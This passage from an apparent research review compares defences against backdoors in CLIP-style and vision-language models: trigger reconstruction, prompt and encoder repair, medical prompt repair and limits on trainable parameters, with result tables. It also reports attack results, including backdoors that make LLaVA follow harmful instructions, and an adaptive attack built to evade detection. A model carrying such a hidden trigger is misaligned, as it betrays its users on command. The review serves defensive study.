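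Their repair experiment is better evidence of transfer. They fine-tuned each backdoored model on labelled images from its own task, adding the reconstructed pattern but keeping the correct answers. For BadCLIP, this reduced the original trigger's success from about 99% to 7.6%, compared with 85.2% after fine-tuning on clean images alone and 73.3% after fine-tuning with random noise added. The pattern found on unrelated photographs was therefore close enough to the attacker's trigger that training with it largely disabled that trigger on the model's usual images. Across all the attacks tested, average success fell from 84.4% to 6.1%, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

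An attacker who knows about the search can make it harder. Jindal and colleagues trained a version of BadCLIP to respond only to the exact trigger by showing the model slightly altered triggers with correct answers. The attack's success fell to 64.07% on training classes and 48.02% on new ones. They report that CLIP-Inspector still detected eight of the ten models. They excluded the UCF101 model from that count because its reconstructed pattern worked on less than 50% of images. The texture model's pattern worked on only 31.54%, so the same rule would reduce the count to seven.

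That attack narrows the set of patterns that activate the backdoor, but not the images on which it works. A backdoor that responded only on satellite views would test the method's main assumption more directly, because a search using everyday photographs might find nothing. The method also relies on a list of possible classes, whereas a captioning model can write almost any sentence, so a similar search would need some guess at the attacker's intended output.

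### Repairs tested on another domain

A repair, like an audit, can miss a backdoor on kinds of images it didn't use. If a defender repairs a model using photographs, the backdoor may stop working on photographs but still work on sketches. Two defences for CLIP address this by fitting the repair on ImageNet and testing it on other image collections.

In *Neural Antidote*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) froze the backdoored model's weights and learned new text prompts for each class. Their method picks a likely target class for each clean image, then finds noise that makes the image resemble pictures of that class. It uses this noise in place of the trigger and adjusts the prompts so that the model still labels the noisy image correctly.

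On ImageNet, the average success rate across seven attacks fell to 0.39%. The hardest attack was the other BadCLIP attack, which poisons CLIP's training data. Its success rate fell from 98.81% to 0.54%, while CleanCLIP, an earlier defence that fine-tunes the whole model on clean image-text pairs, left it at 94.44%.

The repair also held on ImageNetV2, where attack success was only 0.12 percentage points higher than on ImageNet, compared with 3.31 points higher after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.55 after CleanCLIP. ImageNetV2 is a mild test because it contains new photographs of the same classes. Kong and colleagues also tested sketches, artistic renditions and difficult photographs, which are better tests of a change of domain.

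Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, worked on the image encoder instead. They start from the idea that CLIP is vulnerable because it encodes many details that its current task doesn't need, including the trigger. They measure this sensitivity by comparing an image's vector before and after a small change δ:

PR(x, δ) = cos( f(x), f(x + δ) )

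A value near 1 means the change barely affects the encoder f. The defence adds trainable vectors, equal to 0.27% of CLIP's parameters, to the encoder's later layers. One part of the loss rewards correct classification, and the other pushes the image's features away from those of the original backdoored encoder. Training can satisfy both parts only by keeping the features that help with classification and changing the rest.

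On ImageNet, the repair reduced the success rate of the data-poisoning BadCLIP attack from 99.83% to 2.76%. The 89.70% starting point given in the paper's abstract is the attack's success rate after CleanCLIP. Clean accuracy went from 61.33% to 61.81% with the repair.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the defence on ImageNet and found that it still protected the model on object photographs, pet photographs and four ImageNet variants, including sketches. However, it lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs. This is a plausible side effect, because features that are useless for ordinary ImageNet photographs may be useful for unusual ones. A defender therefore needs to check both attack success and clean accuracy on each new domain.

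### Repairing prompts for X-rays and tissue slides

DePLe, the medical defence of Khan and colleagues, hasn't had a similar test. It repairs prompts backdoored by BAPLe, the medical counterpart of BadCLIP. The defender keeps the suspect prompt as a fixed reference and trains a new one on a small set of clean, labelled images:

new prompt = arg min over p of [ classification loss(p) − (1/C) · Σᵢ ‖T(p′, i) − T(p, i)‖² ]

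Here p′ is the suspect prompt, C is the number of classes, and T(p, i) is the text vector for class i with prompt p. The second term rewards class vectors that lie far from the backdoored ones. Neither the encoders nor the trigger is part of the training.

The table compares DePLe with the best of four simple image filters (blurring, strong JPEG compression, median filtering and random pixel replacement). "Best filter" means the one with the lowest attack success, regardless of clean accuracy.

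| Model and dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, DePLe | Attack success, best filter | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, DePLe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedCLIP, COVID X-rays | 99.6% | 5.1% | 52.2% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| MedCLIP, RSNA18 X-rays | 99.5% | 33.4% | 31.8% | 61.0% | 68.0% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC X-rays | 99.1% | 19.2% | 47.6% | 47.2% | 50.5% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID X-rays | 100.0% | 54.4% | 56.8% | 84.1% | 83.4% |
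| BioMedCLIP, RSNA18 X-rays | 99.9% | 30.8% | 51.4% | 63.6% | 57.7% |
| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC X-rays | 99.6% | 42.5% | 53.9% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| PLIP, Kather slides | 98.2% | 21.2% | 42.6% | 87.8% | 94.3% |
| PLIP, PanNuke slides | 96.4% | 46.6% | 74.2% | 83.4% | 83.7% |
| PLIP, DigestPath slides | 96.8% | 36.9% | 87.4% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| QuiltNet, Kather slides | 95.5% | 66.6% | 45.3% | 89.3% | 96.2% |
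| QuiltNet, PanNuke slides | 90.5% | 51.6% | 68.7% | 81.0% | 86.9% |
| QuiltNet, DigestPath slides | 82.0% | 66.4% | 60.2% | 90.3% | 90.5% |

DePLe had the lowest attack success in nine of the twelve cases and usually kept or improved clean accuracy. On MedCLIP's RSNA18 X-rays, one filter had slightly lower attack success than DePLe but nearly halved clean accuracy, to 34.3%. On QuiltNet's DigestPath slides, JPEG compression beat DePLe on both measures.

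The remaining attack success rates are high for a medical system, averaging 31% on X-rays and 48% on tissue slides. Some of these successes may be ordinary errors. The repaired MedCLIP model misclassified 32% of clean RSNA18 X-rays, for example, and some of its mistakes on triggered X-rays would match the attacker's answer by chance. But ordinary errors can't explain much of QuiltNet's 66.6% on Kather slides, where its clean accuracy was 96.2%. The trigger probably still shifts the frozen image encoder's output enough to produce the attacker's answer, even with a new prompt.

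A new prompt trained without the reference would be the natural control. Khan and colleagues report that removing the reference removes the gain in clean accuracy, but the effect of removing it on attack success matters more for security. They also fitted and tested each repair on the same dataset. Since backdoored prompts can transfer between medical models, it would be useful to know whether a prompt repaired on one hospital's X-rays remains safe on another's.

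### Tuning fewer parameters

A defender might also try to prevent the backdoor from forming. Liang and colleagues don't study defences in depth, but their supplement proposes limiting how many parameters instruction tuning can change. They tested this on LLaVA with 3 million trainable parameters, about 350 times fewer than OpenFlamingo's 1.047 billion. None of the eight attacks succeeded on more than 3.2% of images.

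This experiment tests whether an attacker can plant a backdoor, not whether the backdoor transfers. It changes both the model and the number of parameters. LLaVA's captions had CIDEr scores of about 50, far below OpenFlamingo's on COCO, so LLaVA may have learned little about the style of the clean captions either under the restricted tuning. If so, the restriction may have kept the backdoor out only by preventing learning in general.

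Backdoors form easily in LLaVA-1.5 when tuning is less restricted. *BackdoorVLM* froze the vision encoder and tuned the language model and the connecting layers. The table shows attack success when 5% of the data is poisoned. LoRA, a common method, trains small added matrices instead of the full weights.

| Attacker's goal | Patch, full tuning | Patch, LoRA | Blended, full tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
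| Refuse to answer | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Add a fixed sentence | 95.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| Follow harmful instructions | 97.1% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| Call a car a banana | 64.8% | 82.3% | 77.8% |
| Describe the Mona Lisa instead of the image | 59.5% | 93.6% | 98.1% |

The patch worked at least as well with LoRA as with full tuning for every goal, although LoRA trains far fewer parameters. Some of the differences could be chance. Another result for what appears to be the same full-tuning setup was 65.4% for the Mona Lisa goal instead of 59.5%, but that 6-point difference is much smaller than LoRA's 34-point advantage.

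LoRA may still train many more parameters than Liang and colleagues allowed, since even 1% of a seven-billion-parameter model is 70 million. But the CLIP experiments show that training a very small component can be enough to implant a backdoor. Jindal and colleagues trained only a two-layer prompt network, poisoned 10% of the images with the fixed Blended pattern, and got 99.73% attack success on the training classes. Limiting the number of trainable parameters is therefore not a reliable defence by itself, at least for classifiers.

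*BackdoorVLM* doesn't test a change of image domain, so how limiting the trainable parameters affects transfer remains unknown. Limits could even help the attacker if a small set of trainable parameters can learn a simple response to the trigger but not one that also depends on image style. To find out, researchers could train the same VLM under several limits, use enough poisoned examples for the backdoor to form each time, and compare the backdoor's success rate on the original and new domains.
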